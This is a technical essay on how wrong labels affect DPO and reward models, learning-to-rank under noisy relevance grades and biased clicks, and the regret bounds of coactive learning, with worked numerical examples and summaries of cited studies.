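To measure how wrong labels damage language models, Gao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to clean labels. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task they fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) and sampled eight responses per prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. The scores of a "gold" reward model, T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), determined the correct label for each pair.

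The researchers then corrupted between 5 and 50% of the labels using random flips, a Bradley–Terry labeller with an adjustable $\gamma$, or a reward model with Gaussian errors. They trained a model on the noisy pairs with DPO and used the gold model to compare it with the model before DPO. They repeated each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds.

Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Xu and colleagues cite the 30-point drop as a reason to worry about flips without mentioning that it occurred at the highest noise rates. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50% on both tasks. All three kinds of noise did similar harm when their rates were equal.

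The derivation predicts this shape. If a learner's estimate of a preference lies three standard errors from a tie with clean labels, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ reduces that distance to $3(1-2\varepsilon)$ standard errors. The chance of getting the order right is then 99.9% with clean labels, 96% at a flip rate of 20%, 88% at 30%, 73% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Accuracy falls slowly at first because the estimate starts far from a tie, and faster as it gets closer to one. Three standard errors is only an illustrative choice, and a win rate between two models is not the same as the chance of ordering a pair correctly, but both curves have the same general shape.

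The size of the dataset makes it less surprising that training helped at 45% noise. At that rate, each label is worth a hundredth of a clean one, but four pairs for each of around 100,000 prompts would still be equivalent to several thousand clean pairs.

At a 50% flip rate the labels are random, and the calculation predicts that the model learns nothing from them and stays as good as before. But Gao and colleagues found that training on random labels made the model worse, with a win rate below one half. Presumably the updates still changed its text, and arbitrary changes to a model that already writes well are more likely to harm than to help.

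Stronger regularization did not generally reduce the harm from noise. The researchers increased $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A higher $\beta$ sometimes made the results worse, and more dropout made them significantly worse. One likely reason is that both methods restrain learning from correct labels as much as from wrong ones. Filtering out pairs with uncertain labels worked better, though not against random flips.

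In the study, the gold model both supplied the clean labels and scored the results, an advantage that real projects lack. A policy that learned the gold model's quirks would score well, though human judges might disagree with the score. The researchers tested only DPO and small T5 models, and never mixed two kinds of noise.

### A guarantee, and what it assumes

A theorem in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) supports the same pattern. It bounds the population risk, the share of new pairs that the trained model puts in the wrong order. The result covers DPO and two related methods, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss.

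The theorem assumes simplified data. A language model turns each prompt into a vector before it predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Im and Li assume that these vectors lie on a sphere in two clusters of equal size, and that each response is a single token. The correct response is $y_+$ in one cluster and $y_-$ in the other. A number $\gamma$, unrelated to the labeller's $\gamma$ above, measures how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. They also assume that training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

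With $N$ training pairs, vectors of dimension $d$ and sufficiently separated clusters, the risk is with high probability at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, provided that

$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The bound on the risk does not contain $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is as good with flips as without them, up to a threshold that approaches one half as the dataset grows. Rearranging the condition shows that $N$ must grow at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, apart from logarithmic terms. This is the factor from the single-pair calculation, with an extra penalty for loose clusters. Close to $\varepsilon=\frac12$, the expected risk rises almost linearly towards one half. Because the $O$ notation hides a constant, an engineer cannot use the theorem to determine whether,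 say, 35% flips are tolerable with 10,000 pairs.

Im and Li also trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on statements that either match or contradict a described personality. These datasets have cleaner labels than most collections of human preferences, so the researchers could add flips from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points. For one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades, the 8-billion-parameter base model already separated matching from contradicting statements well, with a distance of 18.3 between the centres of the two groups. For another, a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was 5.1. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the first trait than on the second. A 3-billion-parameter model separated the statements less well for both traits and was less robust to flips.

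Measuring how far apart preferred and rejected examples lie in the chosen model's representations takes little compute and can be done before training. These results suggest that flips will probably do more harm if the two groups lie close together. But sorting statements by personality trait is much simpler than choosing between two essays, which may differ in accuracy, tone and length at once. The tests support the theory on tasks that resemble its assumptions, but are weaker evidence about open-ended chat.

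### Measurements on larger and newer models

Later experiments with DPO show a similar curve at moderate noise. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons and measured its win rate against the same model trained on unflipped labels. Plain DPO scored 50.0% with no flips, 45.9% at a flip rate of 10%, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. The win rate fell by about 4 points at each of the first two steps and by about 7 at the third. These win rates are lower than those in the 2024 study partly because the opponent had also been trained on preferences.

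*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares trained models with their starting points, as the 2024 study did, but uses GPT-5 as the judge. It covers Anthropic's HH dialogues and the TL;DR collection of Reddit summaries. The reward models in the table were used to pick the best of 20 responses, not to train a policy, and GPT-5 compared each pick with the starting model's default answer. Each cell gives win rates at 0, 20 and 40% added flips.

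| Model and data | Plain DPO | Plain reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 | 63.4, 55.5, 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 | 81.3, 76.2, 63.3 |

In every row, the win rate fell more between 20% and 40% added flips than between 0% and 20%. DPO's win rate always stayed above 50%, which fits the claim that training on very noisy labels can still help. But at 40% added flips, the responses chosen by the Qwen reward model on HH lost more often than they won. This model already had the lowest win rate before the researchers added any flips, so whether training still helps at a given flip rate evidently depends on how much the model could learn from the original labels.

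The added flips understate the total, because the original labels already contain errors. If both kinds of error are random and independent, their factors multiply:

$$1-2\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{original}})(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{added}})$$

Im and Li cite an estimate that 25 to 30% of the HH labels are wrong. If the original rate is 25%, flipping 20% of the labels brings the total to 35%, and flipping 40% brings it to 45%. The HH results with 40% of labels flipped would then be comparable to those of Gao and colleagues at 45%.

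Other studies found similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3% on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench when trained on the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random and 53.2% when all were. Making half of the labels random flips roughly 25% of them, since a random label is right about half the time. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that the best performance of a Bradley–Terry reward model declines steadily at flip rates of 10 to 20% and falls to chance at 50%. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes plain DPO as highly sensitive to flip rates of 10 to 30% on safety data, so moderate noise may do more damage on some tasks.

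*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies the effect of dataset size. In its experiment, Bradley–Terry noise made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. Performance still followed the scaling trend seen with clean labels, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts the same trend only with more comparisons, which fits the idea that extra labels make up for noise. However, the Bradley–Terry model already assumes this kind of noise, so the result does not show that large datasets correct the distorted scores that random flips produce.

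### Shrinking margins and the location of errors

Accuracy alone may not reveal the damage. Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 HH pairs with different shares of random flips. The average margin on test pairs halved at a flip rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and stayed above 61% up to 30%.

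Much of this follows from the derivation, in which flips shrink gaps long before they reverse an order. A fully fitted gap of 4 halves at a flip rate of about 10%, a gap of 2 at about 20%, and a very small gap at 25%. The smaller model's result falls within that range, but the larger model did better than the calculation predicts. One possible reason is that the larger model's margins had not reached their full size after a single pass through the data, even with clean labels.

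Wu also gives a reason to doubt that only the overall noise rate matters. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the reward signal intact, but flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly eliminated it in both models. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than random flips.

The two results are compatible because the close pairs in the 2024 study had an error rate of at most about one half. If a learner pools similar pairs, their signals add up. Suppose that half of the pairs have 10% flips and the other half have 50%, with the same clean lead in each. The average lead then shrinks to 0.4 of its clean value, as it would with 30% flips throughout. Im and Li likewise expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates differ between samples. Wu, however, reversed every label in the low-margin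 group, where the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is therefore −1, so the learner was consistently trained on the wrong order for those pairs.

A shared bias can make most of the labels in a group of pairs wrong, whereas ordinary indecision cannot, since someone who guesses is still right half the time. If labellers nearly always choose the longer of two almost equally good answers, most labels will be wrong wherever the shorter answer is slightly better, even if the flip rate of the whole dataset is only 20 or 30%. Before relying on the average, an engineer should therefore estimate the flip rate separately for close pairs and for pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

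## Training a ranker on wrong relevance labels and biased clicks

A preference learner receives pairs, but many search engines learn from pages judged separately. An assessor grades each page's relevance to the query, and the training software then derives pairs from these grades. One wrong grade can therefore make every pair that contains the page wrong. It can also remove pairs, which does less harm than reversing them.

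### Three kinds of training loss and NDCG

A pointwise ranker takes one document at a time and learns to predict its label. A pairwise ranker such as RankNet takes two documents with different labels under the same query and learns to score the more relevant one higher. A listwise ranker computes a single loss for all the documents under a query. ListNet, for example, turns their scores into one probability distribution and their labels into another, and penalises the difference between the two.

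All of these losses stand in for the measure that search engineers usually care about, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It rewards relevant documents more the higher they appear:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_i)},\qquad \text{NDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the grade of document $i$. For the query "soda pop and oral hygiene", suppose the dentist's page has grade 2, an article on tooth decay has grade 1 and the soft-drink shop has grade 0. Their gains are 3, 1 and 0. The best order has a DCG of $3+1/1.58=3.63$. Putting the article above the dentist's page lowers the DCG to 2.89 and the NDCG to 0.80. Putting the shop above the article lowers the NDCG only to 0.96, because that mistake is further down the page.

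NDCG changes only when two documents swap places, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. LambdaMART, an ensemble of decision trees that Burges described in 2010, multiplies RankNet's slope for each pair by the change in NDCG that swapping the two documents would cause. This change also depends on the labels. A grade of 4 has a gain of 15, so an irrelevant page given a 4 by mistake can distort training far more than one given a 1.

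### How wrong labels become wrong pairs

Suppose that documents are either relevant or irrelevant, and that each label flips independently with probability 20%. For a pair of one relevant and one irrelevant document, both labels are correct 64% of the time, which gives the right order. Both flip 4% of the time, which reverses the order. In the remaining 32% of cases only one label flips, so the documents have the same label and the pair drops out of training. About 6% ($0.04/0.68$) of the pairs left in training are therefore reversed, compared with 20% for a preference learner with the same flip rate.

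The ranker sees fewer reversed pairs than the preference learner, but it loses some pairs entirely. If a right order counts as +1, a reversed one as −1 and a missing one as 0, the ranker's average signal is $0.64-0.04=0.60$, and the preference learner's is also $0.80-0.20=0.60$. The ranker's signal has a variance of 0.32 instead of 0.64, because missing pairs cause less random variation than reversed ones. Each label is also used in many pairs, so ten relevant and ten irrelevant documents give 100 pairs from 20 labels. But one wrong label affects every pair that uses it, so these pairs contain less information than 100 separate preference judgements.

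The advantage can vanish when relevant documents are rare. Two equally relevant documents should not form a training pair, but at this flip rate they are given a meaningless order 32% of the time. If only one document in ten is relevant, most documents labeled "relevant" are irrelevant ones whose labels flipped. The table shows the resulting mix of training pairs.

| Share of documents that are relevant | Pairs in the right order | Reversed pairs | Pairs of equally relevant documents |
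|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% | 96% |

With 10% relevant documents, right orders outnumber reversed ones by only 28 percentage points of all training pairs, compared with 60 for the preference learner. The meaningless orders point both ways equally often, so they cancel out on average, but the ranker needs more data for this to happen. Errors that depend on content don't cancel out. For example, an assessor who marks every page containing the words "soda pop" as relevant will promote the shop on every query of this kind.

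### Conditions for tolerating the noise

Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, works out when training on flipped labels still favours the better ranker. Label noise is class-conditional if the chance of an error depends on whether the document is truly relevant and on nothing else about it. Let $L(f)$ be the expected loss of a ranker $f$ on correct labels and $\tilde L(f)$ its expected loss on the noisy ones. A loss is order-preserving if, for any two rankers $f$ and $g$,

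$$\tilde L(f)-\tilde L(g)=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(L(f)-L(g)\right)$$

As with preferences, a flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half then narrows the gap between two rankers without changing which is better, and the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

A pointwise or pairwise loss is order-preserving if it is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is the same for every margin $m$. A pair of equally relevant documents then adds a constant to the expected loss, however the ranker orders them. Haddad lists the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, as symmetric, but $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is constant only for margins between −1 and 1. DCG is also order-preserving.

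RankNet's logistic loss fails the test because it grows without limit on reversed pairs. Suppose a ranker orders every pair correctly with a margin of 10, and 10% of the pairs have reversed labels. Its average loss is about 1.0, worse than the 0.69 of a ranker that gives every document the same score. The failure is milder in practice, because training can shrink the margins without changing the order. With margins of 2.2, the same ranker has a loss of 0.33.

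Haddad's proof for pairwise losses uses weights that are correct only if half of the documents are relevant. One can repair it by adding up the loss over all pairs. A relevant–irrelevant pair then contributes

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon^2\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\text{constant}$$

whatever the share of relevant documents. If the software instead averages over the pairs within each query, noise reduces the influence of queries with few relevant documents.

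The flip rate must also be the same for all queries. Suppose ranker A's loss is 0.3 lower than ranker B's on one query and 0.1 higher on another, so A is better overall. If 40% of the labels are wrong on the first query and none on the second, A's advantage shrinks to 0.06 while its disadvantage stays at 0.1, and B looks better. Obscure queries are probably harder to judge than common ones, so this assumption will often fail. The theory also covers only binary labels and errors that do not depend on a page's content.

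Haddad tested linear rankers on four datasets at flip rates from 0 to 49%. A symmetric version of the RankNet loss tended to do best at high noise, while the ordinary losses were competitive at low noise. A symmetric version of the pointwise logistic loss did badly on two web-search datasets at every noise level, even with clean labels, although it tolerates noise in theory. This may be because it is harder to optimise.

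### LambdaMART under injected noise

Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, compared LambdaMART with a listwise loss designed to follow NDCG. The loss is a cross-entropy between two distributions over the documents of a query:

$$\ell=-\sum_i\phi_i\log\rho_i,\qquad \phi_i=\frac{2^{y_i}-\gamma_i}{\sum_j\left(2^{y_j}-\gamma_j\right)},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

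The $s_i$ are the ranker's scores, and each $\gamma_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, redrawn in every round of training. Bruch proves that lowering this loss raises a lower bound on a transformed version of the average NDCG. He compared the new loss with LambdaMART by training the same kind of decision trees with each on two public datasets, Web30K, with about 120 documents per query, and Yahoo, with about 24. On the original labels of Web30K, the new loss reached an NDCG of 50.27% over the top ten results, against 49.94% for LambdaMART. The difference was small but statistically significant over 100 random splits of the data.

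Bruch then added noise in three ways. One test lengthened each training list with random documents from other queries, labelled as irrelevant. Another replaced a share of the grades with random ones, which were 0 half the time and 4 5% of the time. The last simulated users who read a shuffled list from the top and stopped at their first click. Bruch first set these users to click irrelevant documents 5% of the time, then raised this rate in steps of 5 percentage points. In all three tests, LambdaMART lost quality faster than the new loss as noise increased.

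The likely explanation is that LambdaMART reacts more strongly to individual documents. Bruch derives an upper limit on how fast each loss can change with the scores. LambdaMART's limit grows with the square of the list length, reaching 14,400 for 120 documents, while the limit for the cross-entropy loss is 2 at any length. Bruch acknowledges that these limits are loose. The test with added documents is weaker evidence about wrong labels than the other two, because random pages from other queries usually are irrelevant. The cross-entropy loss grows without bound on badly ordered lists, much as the logistic loss does on pairs, so its robustness here cannot come from the symmetry that Haddad describes.

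For newer neural rankers, a language model can supply the relevance labels. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) cites work in which these labels were comparable to crowd workers' labels, and rankers trained on them beat rankers trained on human labels in unfamiliar domains. It also cites discrepancies between language-model and human labels. A language model's mistakes probably depend on what a page says, in which case they are not class-conditional and Haddad's guarantee does not apply. On common queries, many pages match the query equally well, but users find some much more useful. Clicks can reveal that difference, which language models may miss.

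### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Users can click only on results they look at, and they look at the top of the page most. The position-based click model assumes that a click requires two independent things, that the user examines the rank and that the page is relevant:

$$P(\text{click})=q_k\,r$$

Here $q_k$, the propensity, is the probability that a user examines rank $k$, and $r$ is the probability that the user finds the page relevant after examining it. If the page is shown $n$ times at rank $k$, its expected number of clicks is $n\,q_k\,r$. Inverse propensity weighting counts each click as $1/q_k$ clicks, so the expected total becomes $n\,r$, which does not depend on the rank.

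Suppose 100 views give 30 clicks to the page at rank 1, where $q=1$, and 12 clicks to the page at rank 5, where $q=0.2$. The weights turn these into 30 and 60. The raw counts favour the first page, but the second appeals to twice as many of the people who see it. In training, the same weight multiplies the loss for each clicked document:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\text{clicked }i}\frac{\ell_i}{q_{k(i)}}$$

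If the click model is right, this equals, on average, the loss one would get by knowing every relevant document on the page.

Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If views are independent, the estimate of 30 clicks has a standard error of about 4.6, while the estimate of 60 has one of about 16. If users had examined the second page only 5% of the time, we would expect 3 clicks, each counting as 20, and a standard error of 34. A common remedy is to set a minimum for $q$. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, use 0.1, so no click counts as more than ten. This reduces variance but adds bias, because a page with a true propensity of 0.05 then gets only half the credit it should.

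### Wrong propensities and misplaced trust

Collecting more clicks does not correct an error in $q$. If users actually examine rank 5 with probability 0.4, the 12 clicks should count as 30 and the two pages are equally good. An engineer who uses 0.2 instead will keep preferring the second page.

To estimate $q$, she can compare clicks on the same page at different ranks. If a page gets 30 clicks per 100 views at rank 1 and 6 at rank 5, rank 5 has about a fifth of the propensity of rank 1. Pages that never move provide no such comparison. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses this problem for two-tower models, which are popular in industry. In these models, one neural network scores the page's relevance, another scores its position, and the logistic function turns the sum into a click probability. If the pages at rank 5 never appear elsewhere, adding 1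 to all their relevance scores and subtracting 1 from the score for rank 5 changes no prediction, so the clicks cannot determine which scores are right.

Position bias can be estimated if some pages appear at both ranks 1 and 2, others at both 2 and 3, and so on, without every page appearing at every rank. Similar pages at different ranks can also connect those ranks, as long as the relevance network gives similar pages similar scores. In the simulations of *Unidentified and Confounded?*, such models recovered the position bias perfectly even when the ranking never varied. But when the model was based on a wrong account of user behaviour, its errors grew as the rankings became less random, so a good existing search engine can make a flawed correction worse.

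Even a correct average propensity can mislead when users have different habits and tastes, as Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*. Suppose half of the users examine rank 5 with probability 0.35 and the other half with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.2. A page at that rank appeals to 60% of the first half and nobody in the second, so 30 of every 100 users would like it. It gets about 10.5 clicks, and dividing by the average propensity gives an estimate of 52.5. A page with the opposite audience gets an estimate of 7.5. Niu and colleagues propose an estimator that accounts for differences between users and has lower variance than calculating a separate propensity for each user and view. They prove that it is unbiased under some mild assumptions.

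Users trust the engine to put good pages first, so they sometimes click irrelevant results at the top. Suppose users click 15% of the irrelevant pages they examine at rank 1 and all of the relevant ones. A click rate of 30% then means that only about 18% of users find the page relevant, since $(0.30-0.15)/0.85\approx0.18$. Inverse propensity weighting leaves the figure at 30%, because it makes up for missing clicks but does not remove false ones. The correction must subtract the expected false clicks as well as divide by $q$.

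### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for click correction comes from simulations in which artificial users follow a known click model, often the one the correction assumes. In 2022 researchers released real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions and a test set of about 7,000 expert-graded queries. Four correction methods did no better overall than training on the raw clicks.

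Hager, Deffayet and colleagues found that a random ranking scored higher than all the models in that first test, and that the test had used preset propensities instead of estimates from Baidu's own data. They removed placeholder results, estimated new propensities and trained a better language model to represent the queries and pages. The table gives their DCG scores over the first ten results for small neural rankers built on top of that model.

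| Training loss | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Another correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.546 | 7.436 | 7.639 (two-tower) |
| Listwise | 7.844 | 7.885 | 7.890 (dual learning) |
| LambdaRank | 8.233 | – | 8.216 (pairwise debiasing) |

Dual learning estimates relevance and propensities together, and pairwise debiasing learns separate position weights for clicked and unclicked results. LambdaRank weights pairs by NDCG, as LambdaMART does. Switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank raised the score by about 0.7, far more than any correction did. BM25, a formula that matches words and learns nothing from clicks, scored 9.544, more than every model in the table, while a random order scored 6.693.

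The results were less consistent for language models trained from scratch on clicks. With the pointwise loss, the two-tower correction raised the score from 7.251 to 7.456. With the listwise loss, training on raw clicks gave a score of 8.478, but inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 7.450 and dual learning lowered it to 7.802. Hager and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of these differences.

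Position bias was present in the logs, since four estimation methods produced similar, steeply falling propensities. The pointwise corrections also predicted clicks better than uncorrected training did, but they did not reliably improve agreement with the experts. Users and experts may value different pages, and the test set contained candidates from the top 1,000 results, while users had clicked only within the top ten.

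### Replies to the Baidu results

One suspected problem was that Baidu's ranker put relevant pages at the top so consistently that a model could attribute their clicks to position. De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tried two remedies, and neither helped. The plain two-tower model reached an NDCG of 0.375, compared with 0.369 and 0.366 for the remedies and 0.366 for raw clicks. A LambdaMART model trained on a much smaller set of expert labels reached 0.539. The same kind of labels determined the score, which gave LambdaMART an advantage, so the gap does not prove that users would prefer its rankings.

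Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, blame the click model. Among Baidu sessions with at least one click, about two-thirds had exactly one, and only 1.2% had more than two. People stop once they have an answer, so they leave many relevant results unclicked even after seeing them. One earlier method treats unclicked results as irrelevant and gives the most weight to those at ranks users usually examine. Its NDCG was 0.409, well below BM25's 0.477.

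Yu and colleagues add a second weight, for the whole query, that reduces the influence of searches likely to contain many relevant but unclicked results. This raised NDCG from 0.495 with raw clicks to 0.502, while plain inverse propensity weighting scored 0.493. The gain was significant and came mostly from rare queries. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) also accounts for features beyond position, such as a result's height and whether it is a video, and *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2024) accounts for the surrounding results.

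*RewardRank* (2025) trains on whether a list as a whole attracts any click. It reports a DCG of 8.42, compared with 8.23 for LambdaRank trained on raw clicks. RewardRank's score is slightly below the 8.478 that a language model trained on raw clicks reached in the 2024 test, and more than a point below BM25's score there. An engineer who wants a ranker to agree with experts should therefore compare any click-trained ranker with BM25 and with a model trained on even a modest number of expert labels. To satisfy users, she needs a test with real users, because the expert grades may not reflect what users want.

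A live search engine can also learn by changing its rankings and measuring how users' clicks change. Chen and Hofmann simulated this in *Online Learning to Rank* and found that a method that compared whole rankings handled noisy clicks better than methods that estimated how often users would click each document.

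## Learning online from small improvements

A user's clicks on a live search engine can also show a better order for the results they just saw. Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in 2012, uses each improved order to make the next ranking better. In their search example, a user sees the ranking A, B, C, D and clicks on B and D, so the improved ranking is B, D, A, C.

The same method can learn from corrected machine translations, or from the films people rent instead of the one recommended. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) extended the theory and tested it on search and film data.

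### Informative feedback and slack

A correction can be right and still miss most of the available improvement. Suppose pages A, B, C and D are worth 1, 3, 0 and 2 to the user, and page E, in fifth place where she never looks, is worth 5. A ranking's usefulness, as in DCG, is the sum of each page's worth divided by $\log_2(1+\text{rank})$, here over the first four places. The ranking A, B, C, D scores 3.75, the ranking inferred from her clicks, B, D, A, C, scores 4.76, and the best ranking, E, B, D, A, scores 8.32. The inferred ranking therefore gains 1.01 of a possible 4.57, or 22%.

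Feedback is strictly α-informative if it always recovers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement:

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\ \ge\ \alpha\left(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\right),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

Here $\bar y_t$ is the user's improved version of the item shown, and the other symbols are as in the definition of regret. At $\alpha=1$ the user always returns something as good as the best item, while at $\alpha=0.1$ she may close only a tenth of the gap between the item shown and the best one.

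Real users sometimes fall short of any such standard, so the theory adds a slack $\xi_t$ for each round:

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)=\alpha\left(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\right)-\xi_t$$

Suppose the user had clicked only C by accident. The inferred ranking C, A, B, D has a usefulness of 2.99, which is 0.76 worse than the original. With $\alpha=0.2$, the slack is 1.68, made up of 0.91 for the improvement she should have found and 0.76 for the damage. Her clicks on B and D would have had a slack of −0.09, because they recovered slightly more than 20% of the gap. The 2012 theory didn't allow negative slack, but the 2015 version does, so good corrections can offset bad ones.

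Any response fits this equation if the slack is large enough, so the equation restricts how users behave only if we also assume that the average slack is small.

### The preference perceptron

The simplest learner assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of known features, $U(x,y)=w_*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ describes item $y$ in context $x$, and $w_*$ holds the user's true weights, which the learner does not know. Each feature vector has length at most $R$. For rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims divide the features of each of the top five pages by $\log(i+1)$, where $i$ is the page's rank, and add up the results. To find the best ranking for given weights, the learner then only has to sort the pages by the weighted sum of their features.

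The preference perceptron works as follows:

1. Start with all weights at zero, $w_1=0$.
2. For each context $x_t$, show the item $y_t$ with the highest score $w_t\cdot\phi(x_t,y_t)$.
3. Obtain the improved item $\bar y_t$ from the user.
4. Add the difference in features: $w_{t+1}=w_t+\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t)$.

In the search example, changing the ranking from A, B, C, D to B, D, A, C adds 0.37 times the features of B and 0.20 times those of D to the weights. It subtracts 0.50 times the features of A and 0.07 times those of C. If B and D are about dental health, A is a shop and C is neither, the weight on dental content rises by 0.57 and the weight on shops falls by 0.50. If the weights started at zero and page E is also about dental health, E would now tie with B and D for the highest score, even though the user never saw it.

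This kind of generalisation depends on having the right features. If users want plain language but no feature measures it, their corrections will keep producing slack. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that coactive learning assumes complete features from the start, and adds a step in which users criticise examples to make up for missing features.

### Proof of the regret bound

The proof shows that the weight vector cannot grow very long, and that every real improvement by a user makes it point further in the direction of $w_*$. Write $\Delta_t=\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t)$ for the update. Then

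$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=\|w_t\|^2+2\,w_t\cdot\Delta_t+\|\Delta_t\|^2\ \le\ \|w_t\|^2+4R^2$$

The middle term is zero or negative because $\bar y_t$ cannot score higher under $w_t$ than $y_t$, which has the highest score. The last term is at most $4R^2$ because two vectors of length at most $R$ are at most $2R$ apart. Therefore, after $T$ rounds, $\|w_{T+1}\|\le 2R\sqrt T$.

The final weight vector is the sum of all the updates, so its product with the true weights equals the total improvement that users made:

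$$w_*\cdot w_{T+1}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_*\cdot\Delta_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\right)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. This gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\right)\le 2R\,\|w_*\|\sqrt T$$

Replacing each improvement with $\alpha$ times the regret minus the slack, and dividing by $\alpha T$, gives the bound on average regret:

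$$\text{REG}_T\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

The algorithm never uses $\alpha$, and the bound holds for every $\alpha$ with its matching slacks. It also holds for queries in any order, even if every query is new.

The limit on total improvement holds whatever the users do. But users may stop improving a ranking because it is good or because they cannot find anything better. An excellent page in fiftieth place can stay there indefinitely if nobody scrolls that far. When a user leaves a ranking unchanged, the slack equals $\alpha$ times the regret of that round. If all users do this, the upper bound on the regret becomes the regret itself plus a positive number, so it guarantees nothing.

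### Slow learning and permanent error

Suppose $R=\|w_*\|=1$, so usefulness lies between −1 and 1 and regret is at most 2. The table shows the bound for different kinds of feedback.

| $\alpha$ | Average slack | Bound after 10,000 rounds | Bound after 1,000,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

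Weak feedback slows learning but does not stop it. When $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the learner needs 100 times as many rounds to reach the same bound. A small persistent error in the feedback, such as an average slack of 0.01, adds a constant term to the bound that more rounds do not remove. That term is ten times as large when $\alpha$ is 0.1 as when it is 1.

The feedback does not have to be an improvement every time. In a second version of the theorem, users only need to improve the item on average:

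$$\mathbb E\left[U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\right]=\alpha\left(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\right)-\bar\xi_t$$

The expectation is over the user's possible responses to the same item. The bound has the same form, with expected regret on the left and $\bar\xi_t$ in place of $\xi_t$. The proof is nearly the same, because $w_t\cdot\Delta_t$ is still at most zero for every response the user might give.

Under this version, if a user normally recovers half of the gap but with probability $\varepsilon$ makes the item worse by the same amount, the expected improvement is $0.5(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the gap. These errors therefore lower $\alpha$ and add no slack. The number of rounds coactive learning needs grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in the earlier calculation for random label flips in a fixed dataset.

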